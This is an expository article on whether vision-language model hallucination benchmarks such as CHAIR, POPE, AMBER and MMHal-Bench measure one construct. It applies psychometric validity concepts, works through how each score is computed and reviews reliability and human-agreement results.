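# Do Hallucination Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models Measure a Single Construct?

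## What would it mean for these benchmarks to measure one thing?

A vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, Gemini or Qwen-VL, takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs and answer questions about images, and also in fields such as medical imaging and driving, where a wrong description can do harm. The models sometimes describe things that are not in the image, which researchers call hallucination. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) separates text that contradicts the image from text that contradicts established knowledge, as when a model mistakes a photograph of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Benchmarks that check a model's text against the image test for output that the image does not support.

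Si, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Two Causes, Not One*. A photograph shows a toilet and no sink, but the model answers yes when asked whether each is in the image. Toilets and sinks often appear together in training data, and Si and colleagues think the model treats part of the toilet as evidence of a sink. This error is called fabrication, which means stating that something is in the image when it is not. The opposite error is omission, which means failing to mention, or denying, something that is there. In another of their pictures, a person holds a spoon, but the model answers that there is no spoon.

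A model can also name the right object and get its details wrong. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that detect errors in captions, includes wrong attributes (a red car described as blue) and wrong relations (a man "riding" a horse when he is standing next to it).

Researchers classify hallucinations differently. According to *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026), early work dealt mainly with objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks, which leaves out omissions. *RelCheck* (2026), a paper on correcting spatial errors, puts fabricated and omitted objects in one category. A wrong count is an attribute error in *RelCheck*, an object error in the survey by Chen and colleagues, and a separate type in *HalDec-Bench*. If a model calls a dog a cat, *HalDec-Bench* records one object error, though the caption both adds a cat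 and omits the dog. Because of these differences, two benchmarks can give different results for the same model even if they use the same scoring method.

The scoring differs too. Caption-based scores such as CHAIR compare the objects in a caption with a list of what the image contains. In yes/no benchmarks such as POPE, the model answers whether a named object is present. In judge-scored benchmarks, another model grades a free answer. Mitigation methods change training or text generation with the aim of reducing hallucination. Papers that propose them often report a better score in one of these formats and conclude that the model now fabricates less, but this follows only if the score tracks fabrication.

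A mitigation method may reduce omissions, where a model denies objects that are present, while increasing fabrications, where it affirms objects that are absent. Si and colleagues found this when they tested visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts a model's predictions for a distorted image from its predictions for the original. They applied it to LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open model, on POPE questions. Omissions fell and fabrications rose, especially on questions about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones present. An accuracy figure can hide this trade-off. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model denies 20% of present objects and affirms 8% of absent ones. If half the questions are about present objects and half about absent ones, its accuracy is 86%. If a mitigation method changes those error rates to 10% and 12%, accuracy rises to 89% even though fabrications increase by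 half.

### Constructs and the evidence for them

Psychologists faced this problem because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that their test performance is assumed to reflect. Their example is a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat on hearing that he has failed an exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating, but a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to be defended against other explanations. For instance, the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over exams. Addressing that possibility takes further evidence, such as a strong correlation with an existing anxiety scale and negligible correlations with social class and career aims.

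Hallucination scores are in the same position. Anyone with the photograph can see that there is no sink in it, so a single fabrication is observable, but a model's general tendency to fabricate across images and kinds of request is not. A POPE score needs little justification as a record of how many POPE questions a model got right, but much more as a measure of how much the model fabricates. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, and that a mathematics benchmark score matters only as an estimate of that ability.

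Reliability is how far a test gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it, and it needs to be known before asking what the test measures. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale, with reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait and validity as agreement between two very different ways. Rewording the POPE questions and running them again therefore tests reliability, while comparing the answers with the same model's captions tests something closer to validity. Low reliability also limits how strongly a test can correlate with any other test. In classical test theory, two tests with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 should not correlate above about 0.63 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.5), even if they measure the same construct.

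Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. If captions and yes/no questions both measure fabrication, the models that invent the most objects in captions should also answer yes most often when asked about absent objects. Discriminant validity requires measures of different constructs to agree less. Campbell and Fiske insisted that a test can fail by correlating too strongly with tests from which it should differ. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies these ideas to language-model benchmarks, whose results should correlate "with, and only with," tests for similar phenomena.

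Criterion validity is agreement with a trusted standard. For hallucination benchmarks, the natural standard is human judgment, where people compare the model's responses with the images and mark the errors. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a criterion may be no better than the test. Their example was a psychiatrist's rating of "compulsive rigidity", which, much like the test, rests on a few glimpses of behaviour. People judging captions have better evidence, because they can look at the picture. But their judgments can only show whether a caption score counts the errors in captions correctly. A score that does may still be a poor guide to how the same model answers yes/no questions.

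Cronbach and Meehl also considered what happens when scores change. Suppose coaching raises pupils' scores on a mental test. If their schoolwork also improves, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If only the scores improve, the pupils have learned test-taking, and a test whose scores can be raised this way is a poor measure. A mitigation method that raises a model's POPE score but leaves its captions unchanged looks like coaching that improves only test scores.

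### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske described every test as a "trait-method unit", meaning that its scores vary partly with the trait of interest and partly with the procedure. A single test cannot separate the two, and neither can a single correlation. Scores on two yes/no benchmarks may correlate because both measure fabrication, or because some models answer yes more readily than others. Campbell and Fiske therefore proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

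The invented example below has two traits, fabricating objects and misreading printed text. Each trait is measured in two formats: yes/no questions ("Is there a sink?", "Does the sign say OPEN?") and free descriptions that researchers check for errors. All four scores are error rates, and each correlation is calculated across a set of models.

| | Fabrication, yes/no | Misreading, yes/no | Fabrication, description | Misreading, description |
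|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, yes/no | (0.90) | | | |
| Misreading, yes/no | 0.25 | (0.88) | | |
| Fabrication, description | **0.70** | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Misreading, description | 0.18 | **0.68** | 0.22 | (0.90) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities and should be the highest in the table. The bold values are correlations between measures of the same trait in different formats. They are the evidence of convergent validity, so they should be well above zero. They should also exceed 0.15 and 0.18, the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor format. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement almost too obvious to state, but found that published tests often failed it. A harder requirement is that the bold values exceed 0.25 and 0.22, the correlations between different traits measured in the same format. Their last condition is that the traits show the same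 pattern of correlations within and across formats, which is informative only with three or more traits.

Now suppose that, with the same reliabilities, the two yes/no scores correlate at 0.72 and the two description scores at 0.66, while the two fabrication scores correlate at only 0.20 and the two misreading scores at 0.24. This pattern would indicate a format effect. A model's yes/no score for misreading would predict its yes/no score for fabrication far better than its description score for fabrication would. One cause could be a general tendency to answer yes, which would produce errors about both absent sinks and words that are not on the sign. A researcher who ran only the two yes/no tests would see the 0.72 correlation and might mistake it for evidence of a common visual weakness.

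Campbell and Fiske reprinted a 1934 study that scored schoolchildren on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive in two ways, by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. Classmates seem to have formed one overall impression of a child and rated every trait by it.

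Whether a format effect is a nuisance depends on the purpose of the measurement. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a tendency to agree with statements distorts the results of one researcher's questionnaire but is what another researcher wants to study. Similarly, a model's tendency to answer yes may matter a great deal to someone using it for yes/no questions. The tendency becomes a problem when a paper generalizes it to everything the model writes.

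The correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are tested. Campbell and Fiske warned that correlations shrink when the people tested differ little on the trait. A comparison of a dozen similar open models could show weak agreement for this reason alone. Mixing small old models with large new ones could inflate the correlations, because the better models may do better at everything.

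### Four possible answers

The benchmarks may measure one construct, a general tendency to write what the image does not support. *RelCheck* cites work by Zhou and colleagues that offers a plausible mechanism: models learn which things go together in training data, and these associations then override what is in the image. A model that has often seen men riding horses may describe a man as riding when he is only standing beside the horse. *RelCheck* holds that the mechanism applies equally to objects and relations. If so, models that fabricate more objects should also invent more relations, in every format, and hallucination scores should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on ordinary vision tests.

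The benchmarks may instead measure several distinct kinds of hallucination. Fabrication scores would then agree across formats but agree only weakly with scores for wrong relations, even within one format. Fabrication and omission could be negatively correlated, since a model that more readily says an object is present will tend to miss fewer objects and invent more.

The scores might also just measure general visual ability. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the results of a psychological test of "social intelligence" as a matrix. Three social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with differently constructed subtests of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.40, so there was no sign of a separate social ability. If hallucination benchmarks are like this, they will correlate just as strongly with tests of counting or chart reading as with one another, and much of the correlation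 should disappear after adjusting for general ability. Kearns found a similar pattern in text-only benchmarks, where a standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size.

The scores may instead mostly reflect the format of the test. A model's score on a yes/no hallucination benchmark would then be closer to its scores on other yes/no tests, whatever their subject, than to its hallucination score on captions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found some cases in which shared design mattered more than shared concept.

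| If the scores mostly reflect | Fabrication in two formats | Fabrication and wrong relations | Hallucination and ordinary visual tests | Does a shared format raise correlations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One construct | high | high | clearly lower | little |
| Several kinds of hallucination | high | low | low | little |
| General visual ability | high | high | equally high | little |
| Format effects | low | low | low | a lot |

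The two middle columns assume that the scores come from different formats. If the formats were the same, that alone could produce a high correlation.

Actual results will probably be a mixture, and some mixtures are hard to interpret. Campbell and Fiske discussed a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial items. By one estimate, 61% of the systematic variation came from a general factor, about a fifth from the type of item and only about a tenth from the difference between mechanical and electrical content. The general factor could have been practical competence, but it could equally have been skill at multiple-choice tests, since both types of item were multiple choice. Only methods and traits that differed more could have shown which it was. For hallucination benchmarks, this is a reason to compare yes/no answers with free captions, not only with another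 set of short questions.

### When the parts need not correlate

Weak agreement between two tests is harder to interpret than strong disagreement with a known standard. Campbell and Fiske gave three explanations for why two methods of measuring a trait might not converge: neither measures it well, one measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing and the behaviour depends on the test. Cronbach and Meehl observed that a low correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the first test, the second test or the construct.

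The tests may also be sound and the concept a sum of distinct parts. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) distinguishes two ways a concept can relate to its measures. In the first, the concept affects the measures. Someone whose sense of their own health improves will probably rate their health higher and also report more satisfaction with it, so the two answers should correlate. In the second, each measure adds to the concept. Changing jobs, getting married and moving house all add to a person's exposure to stressful events, but someone who changes jobs need not marry in the same year. Measures of this kind need not correlate, and dropping one changes the concept.

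Bollen and Bauldry suggest telling the two apart by imagining a change in the underlying variable and asking whether every measure would change with it. If hallucination is a single disposition to rely on familiar associations rather than the image, weakening it should make a model less likely both to report a sink that isn't there and to say someone is riding a horse when no one is. If "hallucination" is simply the total of whatever a model gets wrong about a picture, a method could fix the first error without affecting the second.

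Si and colleagues hold a view close to the second, at least for objects. They attribute fabrication to false associations, and omission to low confidence in features the model has picked up. In the spoon picture, their maps of the model's attention (the weight its computations give to each part of the image) show it concentrated on the spoon, even though the model answered no. This makes separate causes plausible, but it does not establish how the two errors vary from one model to another, which is what a correlation between benchmarks would reflect.

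Some psychometricians criticize the idea of composite concepts. Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) gave *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, their defence of measures that act as causes, the subtitle "A Minority Report". The idea also makes correlations less decisive as evidence for or against a single construct. In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) notes that a coherent composite can have uncorrelated parts, and that measures can correlate merely because they share a method or wording.

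However, treating hallucination as a composite would explain only some disagreements between benchmarks. It would explain why a score for invented objects ranks models differently from a score for wrong relations, but not why caption-based and yes/no scores for invented objects rank them differently, if both are meant to measure how much a model fabricates in general. It also does not justify measuring one part and reporting on the whole. On the composite view, fewer false answers about absent sinks means that one part of hallucination has decreased, and whether hallucination as a whole has fallen depends on what happened to the other parts.

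## How is each kind of hallucination score computed?

Most hallucination scores are the share of mentioned objects, captions or answers that are wrong. They differ mainly in where the list of correct facts comes from and where the claims checked against it come from. The claims come either from a caption the model writes or from yes/no questions the tester chose in advance.

### Caption-based scores

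Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) for captioning systems that wrote one sentence about each photograph. It has an object version and a caption version:

- CHAIRi = mentioned objects that are not in the image ÷ all mentioned objects
- CHAIRs = captions that mention at least one such object ÷ all captions

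In one of their examples, a system wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph has no bench. The caption mentions a woman, a phone and a bench, so CHAIRi is 1/3. For CHAIRs, the whole caption counts as wrong.

The images come from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions and outlines of objects from 80 classes. CHAIR covers only those 80 classes. A program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms, which maps "player" to "person", for example. An extra rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. Words that match none of the classes are left out of both the numerator and the denominator, so mentioning a rainbow or a lamp post that isn't in the image doesn't affect the score.

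Rohrbach and colleagues count an object as present if it appears in either the outline labels or the human captions. The labels alone would make some correct captions look wrong, because MS-COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, and people call both "tables". The human captions alone would do the same, because people rarely mention everything in a picture. Using only one source raised the measured hallucination rate, and most of the additional errors were not real.

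Researchers now apply CHAIR to models that write whole paragraphs. *OPERA* (2023), a paper on a mitigation method, took 500 random images from the MS-COCO 2014 validation set, asked each model to describe them in detail and allowed up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). *VIGOR* (2026), which tests another mitigation method on the models LLaDA-V and Lumina-DiMOO, reports CHAIR at both 64 and 512 tokens. Length matters particularly for the caption version, CHAIRs, because one wrong object marks the whole description as hallucinated, however long it is. A CHAIRs score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and the length limit.

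OpenCHAIR, which Ben-Kish and Yanuka (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, introduced, removes the restriction to 80 classes. Its images are synthetic: a text-to-image model produced them to go with captions that mention a wide range of objects. According to the survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), the scoring program extracts the concrete objects from the tested model's caption and queries a language model to find the hallucinated ones, where CHAIR would use its synonym list. *AdaIAT* (2026), which ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 OpenCHAIR images, gives the formula:

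- OpenCHAIR = hallucinated objects ÷ (hallucinated objects + real objects)

The language model can also label an object "uncertain", and uncertain objects are excluded from the score. A caption with six real objects, two hallucinated and two uncertain scores 2/8, or 25%, although only 20% of its objects were labeled "hallucinated". The score still comes from counting objects, but it now also depends on how readily the language model uses the "uncertain" label. THRONE, another test of objects in free-form text, also uses language models, all of them open-source.

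*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on captioning and on yes/no questions. Its 1,004 images come from Unsplash, a free photo site, and from the MS-COCO 2014 test set, which has no annotations and so was not used as training data. Annotators listed every visible object in each image, including background such as floors and carpets. The lists cover 337 object classes, about four times as many as MS-COCO.

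For the captioning half, the prompt is simply "Describe this image." Software extracts the nouns from the response and discards those outside the 337 classes. Each response then gets four scores:

- CHAIR = mentioned objects that are not in the image ÷ all mentioned objects
- Cover = mentioned objects that are in the image ÷ all annotated objects in the image
- Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above zero, otherwise 0
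- Cog = mentioned objects from a list of likely inventions ÷ all mentioned objects

Cover measures object recall, so it reflects omissions, which CHAIR does not. For Cog, the annotators listed absent objects that a model might well hallucinate in each image.

Wang and colleagues calculate AMBER's object-level CHAIR slightly differently from usual. They score each response and then average the scores, whereas *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), a study of earlier vision-language models, pools the objects from all captions and calculates a single score. Suppose one caption mentions two objects, one of them wrong, and another mentions eight, all correct. Pooling gives 1/10, or 10%, while averaging gives 25%, the mean of 50% and 0%.

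The object and caption versions can also rank models differently. In the AMBER results, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered more of the objects in the images (67.1% against 49.4%). A smaller share of the objects it mentioned were wrong, but it mentioned more of them, so each description had more chances to contain an error.

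The software that extracts nouns also makes some mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that it may label the colour "orange" as a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object.

### Yes/no scores

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) after finding that CHAIR results changed with the wording of the prompt. It also avoids the hand-written rules for finding objects in captions. They took 500 images from the MS-COCO validation set, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions per image in the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three of the six name objects that are present and three name objects that are absent. Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways:

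- Random: any classes that are not in the image.
- Popular: the classes that are most common in the whole dataset, leaving out those in the image.
- Adversarial: the absent classes that most often appear together with the objects in the image. For a photograph of a toilet, a sink would be a likely choice.

Each setting has 3,000 questions. A program looks for "yes" or "no" in each reply, but this can fail when a model answers without using either word.

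Li and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the yes-rate, with F1 as the main score. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, recall is the share of present objects that the model affirms, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. They do not report the false-yes rate, the share of absent objects that the model affirms, although it is the closest of these quantities to fabrication. If *r* is recall and *f* is the false-yes rate, then, with half the objects present:

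- accuracy = (*r* + 1 − *f*) ÷ 2
- yes-rate = (*r* + *f*) ÷ 2
- precision = *r* ÷ (*r* + *f*)
- F1 = 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r* + *f*)

Combining the first two lines gives *f* = yes-rate − accuracy + ½, so readers can calculate the false-yes rate from any paper that reports accuracy and the yes-rate. For InstructBLIP, an open model from 2023, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.7% and a yes-rate of 55.2% in the random setting, which gives a false-yes rate of about 16%. The same calculation gives 31% in the popular setting and 45% in the adversarial one. With the same model and images, changing only the absent objects nearly tripled the measured rate of fabrication, while recall stayed between 93% and 94%.

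A model that answers yes to every question has *r* = 1 and *f* = 1, so its accuracy is 50% but its F1 is 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, another early open model, got exactly these scores in the popular and adversarial settings because it always answered yes.

Li and colleagues also built a version of POPE that replaces human labels with labels from SEEM, a program that divides an image into labelled regions. On MS-COCO images in the adversarial setting, MiniGPT-4's F1 was 62.7% with SEEM's labels and 71.4% with the human ones. They attribute the gap to SEEM's finer labelling. As with CHAIR, the score depends partly on who or what labelled the objects in the image.

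The yes/no half of AMBER has 4,924 questions about the existence of objects, 7,628 about their attributes and 1,664 about relations between them. The attribute questions cover an object's state (such as its colour or shape), number and action. The relation questions test only whether two objects are in direct contact, so they would not reveal that a model has confused left with right.

Every existence question names an absent object, so the correct answer is always no. A model that always answered no would get them all right, and these questions cannot show whether a model denies objects that are present. Wang and colleagues calculate accuracy over all question types, including questions whose answer is yes, so that a model that always answers no does not get a high overall score.

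AMBER's F1 is not comparable with POPE's, because AMBER calculates precision and recall for the answer "no" and POPE for the answer "yes". For example, the early model mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 98.7% of the adversarial POPE questions and got an F1 of 66.8%, close to what a model gets by always saying yes. It also answered yes to most AMBER questions, but its F1 there was 18.9%.

Wang and colleagues combine the two halves of their benchmark in an overall score:

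- AMBER Score = (1 − CHAIR + F1) ÷ 2

CogVLM and LLaVA-1.5 had almost the same overall score, 83.4 and 83.5. CogVLM hallucinated less in its descriptions (a CHAIR of 5.6% against 7.8%), but LLaVA-1.5 did better on the questions (an F1 of 74.7% against 72.3%). Averaging the two formats hides this difference and gives them equal weight, even though they may not measure the same thing.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) covers a much wider range of errors. It has 1,129 yes/no questions and 346 images, including charts, maps, posters and optical illusions. Human experts edited 181 of the images to change the correct answer to a question. For example, they might alter a chart and ask the same question about both versions. Some questions come without an image, to test what the model answers from memory.

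Guan and colleagues score HallusionBench by accuracy over all questions, the share of images for which every answer is correct, and the share of questions answered correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V scored 31.4% on the last measure, and the other models they tested scored below 16%. On that measure, a model that always says yes gets no credit for a question whose answer changes between versions. GPT-4 marks the replies, but it only compares each one with a fixed yes or no, so HallusionBench belongs with the yes/no benchmarks. Many of its questions, such as those about charts or geometry, test reasoning as much as whether a model invents things.

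### Judge-scored benchmarks

A judge can grade an open answer without a fixed list of objects. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced MMHal-Bench in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, partly because they found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes contradicted its detailed descriptions. The benchmark has 96 questions about images from OpenImages, a public photograph collection. The questions fall into eight types, including attributes, counts, comparisons, spatial relations and descriptions of the whole image. One type covers things that are not in the image, such as a question about whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry when the bread has no jam.

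Sun and colleagues selected questions on which the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinated. As one would expect, that model then had the lowest average score of the eleven they tested. They found that the questions also caused other models to hallucinate.

The judge was GPT-4, in a version that could read only text. It never saw the picture. For each question it received the names of object categories in the image, the question, an answer written by a person and the model's response. The prompt also contained five worked examples. GPT-4 then chose a rating from 0 to 6:

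| | Very informative, with good analysis | Very informative | Somewhat informative | Not informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucination | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Hallucination | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Sun and colleagues report the average rating and a hallucination rate. They give no formula for the rate, but the labels imply that it is the share of responses rated 0, 1 or 2. The average reflects informativeness as well as hallucination, so it can improve when the rate does not. For example, their 7-billion-parameter model LLaVA-SFT+ had an average of 1.76 and a hallucination rate of 67%. After further training on human preferences, the average rose to 2.05, but the rate barely changed, at 68%, a difference of about one response across the 96 questions.

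The worked examples also determine what the judge counts as an error. In one, the model says there is one cat when there are two, which counts as a hallucination. In another, the model recognizes an airport but does not say that it is in Houston, which does not count as a hallucination. The prompt explicitly allows omissions. The judge may still rate a response lower for being less informative, but an omission alone should not push the rating below 3.

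The judge has changed since 2023. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses GPT-4o to rate answers to the same 96 questions. Differences between its scores and those from 2023 could come from the judge as well as the models.

GAVIE (GPT4-Assisted Visual Instruction Evaluation) does not use a human answer. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) assembled 1,000 instructions generated by GPT-4 and checked them by hand. Some contain false premises, such as an invented object or a real object with the wrong colour. Most of the images come from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people have captioned separate regions of each image, typically about 21.

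GPT-4 again works from text, using the region captions and their coordinates, the instruction, and the model's response. It gives two scores from 0 to 10. Relevancy measures whether the response follows the instruction, and accuracy measures whether it fits the image. An accuracy of 9 or 10 means completely accurate, 6 to 8 means minor errors, 3 to 5 means partly accurate, and 0 to 2 means mostly or completely wrong.

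Liu and colleagues report averages of these scores but no hallucination rate. A researcher could count every response below 9 as a hallucination, but that would be a new rule, and it would not separate fabrication from other errors, because a 7 might mean the model invented a minor object or got a colour wrong.

### One image in all three formats

In an example photograph, a person sits on a bench with a white dog, and there is a car behind them. A model captions it "A person with a brown dog and a frisbee," although there is no frisbee in the photograph.

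The caption names a person, a dog and a frisbee, but the frisbee is not in the picture, so CHAIRi is 1/3. Because it contains a hallucinated object, the caption also counts as one wrong caption for CHAIRs. It mentions two of the four objects in the picture, the person and the dog, so object recall is 2/4. The word "brown" does not affect any of these scores.

Now suppose that a tester asks the same model six questions in the style of POPE:

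| Is there ... in the image? | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| a person | yes | yes |
| a dog | yes | yes |
| a car | yes | yes |
| a frisbee | no | **yes** |
| a backpack | no | no |
| a bicycle | no | no |

Five of the six answers are right, so accuracy is 83%. The yes-rate is 4/6, or 67%. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/3, which gives an F1 of 86%. The false-yes rate is 1/3.

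The caption left out the car, but the model said the car was present when asked. An omission in a caption therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to recognize the object. The frisbee error appears only because the tester happened to ask about a frisbee. If the third absent object had been an umbrella and the model had correctly said it was absent, accuracy would have been 100% with the same false caption.

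For a judge-scored version, the question is "Describe this image." Following the MMHal-Bench procedure, the judge receives the category names (person, dog, bench, car) and a human answer, such as "A person is sitting on a bench beside a white dog, with a car in the background." It compares the caption with this answer and should flag both the frisbee and the brown dog. It might rate the caption 1 (somewhat informative, with hallucination), which would count towards the hallucination rate. On GAVIE's accuracy scale, the caption might get a 4 or a 5.

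Of the three scores in this example, only the judge's can reflect the wrong colour, and only because the human answer describes the dog as white. If the human answer had been just "a dog", the judge would have had no basis for marking "brown" as wrong. A yes/no benchmark can also test colour, as AMBER does, but someone has to write the question "Is the dog brown in this image?"

A small change to the caption can affect each score differently. Suppose a mitigation method removes the frisbee, leaving "A person with a brown dog." CHAIRi falls from 1/3 to 0, and object recall stays at 2/4. The judge should still report a hallucination, because the caption still describes the dog as brown. The POPE score might not change, because the model could still output "yes" when asked about a frisbee.

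In the table below, "if asked" means an error counts only when the tester has written a question about it. "If in the reference" means the judge can detect the error only from the text it receives about the image.

| Score | Fabricated object | Omission | Wrong attribute | Wrong relation | Who chooses what is asserted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | yes, within 80 classes | no | no | no | the model |
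| OpenCHAIR | yes, any concrete object | no | no | no | the model |
| AMBER, captions | yes, within 337 classes | yes, through Cover | no | no | the model |
| POPE | if asked | if asked, as a denial | no | no | the tester |
| AMBER, yes/no | if asked | no direct test | if asked | if asked, direct contact only | the tester |
| HallusionBench | if asked | if asked | if asked | if asked | the tester |
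| MMHal-Bench | if in the reference | denials count as errors; silence can only lower informativeness | if in the reference | if in the reference | the model, in reply to the tester's question |
| GAVIE | if in the reference | denials can lower accuracy; no separate measure of silence | if in the reference | if in the reference | the model, in reply to the tester's instruction |

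## Are the scores repeatable, and do they agree with human readers?

In *Evaluating the Quality of Hallucination Benchmarks for Large Vision-Language Models*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the reliability and criterion validity of POPE, HallusionBench, OpenCHAIR, MMHal-Bench, GAVIE and both halves of AMBER. They ran the benchmarks on 20 checkpoints (saved versions of models) from nine families of open models released in 2023: BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, InternLM-XComposer, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4, MiniGPT-v2, Otter, Qwen-VL and Shikra. Some of the 20 are the same model with a different task label in the prompt, so there are fewer than 20 independent models.

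Three of their measures are Pearson correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and show how closely two lists of scores follow a straight line. If *S* is the list of the models' scores on the original benchmark and *S′* is a second list, then:

- *r*(*S*, *S′*) = covariance of *S* and *S′* ÷ (standard deviation of *S* × standard deviation of *S′*)

The second list depends on the measure:

- Test-retest reliability uses scores from a second run of the same benchmark with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run).
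- Parallel-forms reliability uses scores on a reworded version. Yan and colleagues turned the yes/no questions into negative ones with the opposite correct answer, and replaced captioning prompts and open questions with synonymous ones.
- Criterion validity uses scores from an expert, who read every model's responses to 100 randomly chosen items and marked whether each response contained a hallucination.

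The revised version of February 2026 also reports content validity, which is the number of valid items (clear and correctly labelled) divided by the number of all items. The correlations in the 2024 version were:

| Benchmark | Format | Same test again | Reworded test | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no | yes/no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| HallusionBench | yes/no | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
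| AMBER, captions | caption-based | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | caption-based | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | judge-scored | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| GAVIE | judge-scored | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.31 |

The 2024 version used GPT-3.5 to judge MMHal-Bench and GAVIE. In the revised version, which uses GPT-4o, scores on these benchmarks correlate at 0.88 to 0.91 with scores on their reworded forms and at 0.75 to 0.79 with human judgment. Much of the earlier disagreement with people probably arose because GPT-3.5 was a weak judge. In both versions, though, rewording changes the yes/no results most and the judge-scored results least, while agreement with people is highest for yes/no questions.

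### Reversed yes/no questions

The two runs of POPE correlated at 0.9996, but a high correlation is easy to achieve here because one-word answers leave little room for randomness, and a model gives the same answers every time under greedy decoding.

Li and colleagues had already tested rewordings of POPE when they introduced it. They asked the first LLaVA model the same questions in four ways, such as "Is there a sink in the image?" and "Can you see a sink in the image?" F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four wordings of a captioning prompt. Li and colleagues concluded that POPE was more stable. However, the experiment could hardly have revealed instability in POPE, because this LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of the questions, and a model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7% with any wording.

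Yan and colleagues' version is much harsher, because a negative question reverses the correct answer. A model that reports the same thing about the image both times should have a reversed yes-rate equal to 100% minus its original one. Several models were nowhere near this:

| Model | Accuracy, POPE | Accuracy, reversed | Yes-rate, POPE | Yes-rate, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP (Flan-T5-XL) | 82.1% | 81.2% | 43.9% | 59.6% |
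| InstructBLIP (Vicuna-7B) | 83.1% | 36.8% | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 82.7% | 80.2% | 43.9% | 58.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.5% | 56.9% | 47.8% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Otter | 66.1% | 46.1% | 75.9% | 80.4% |

(The 2024 version prints these figures under AMBER's name and AMBER's under POPE's. The share of correct "yes" answers, which is half in POPE, shows the swap, and so do the accuracies in its other tables.)

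Qwen-VL-7B answered yes to about a third of the original questions, so it should have answered yes to about two thirds of the reversed ones, but it did so for only 2%. Its accuracy fell to 50%, which is what it would get by always saying no, since half the correct answers were yes. Otter answered yes to more than three quarters of the questions in both versions. Both patterns are signs of answer bias, a preference for one answer whatever the question.

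Answer bias does not explain every case. InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B answered yes about half the time on both the original and reversed questions, yet its accuracy dropped to 37% on the reversed ones, well below chance. This would be expected if the model overlooked the negation and answered the original question. InstructBLIP with Flan-T5-XL lost less than one point. The two models share an image encoder but use different language models, so image encoding explains little of the gap between them on the reversed questions.

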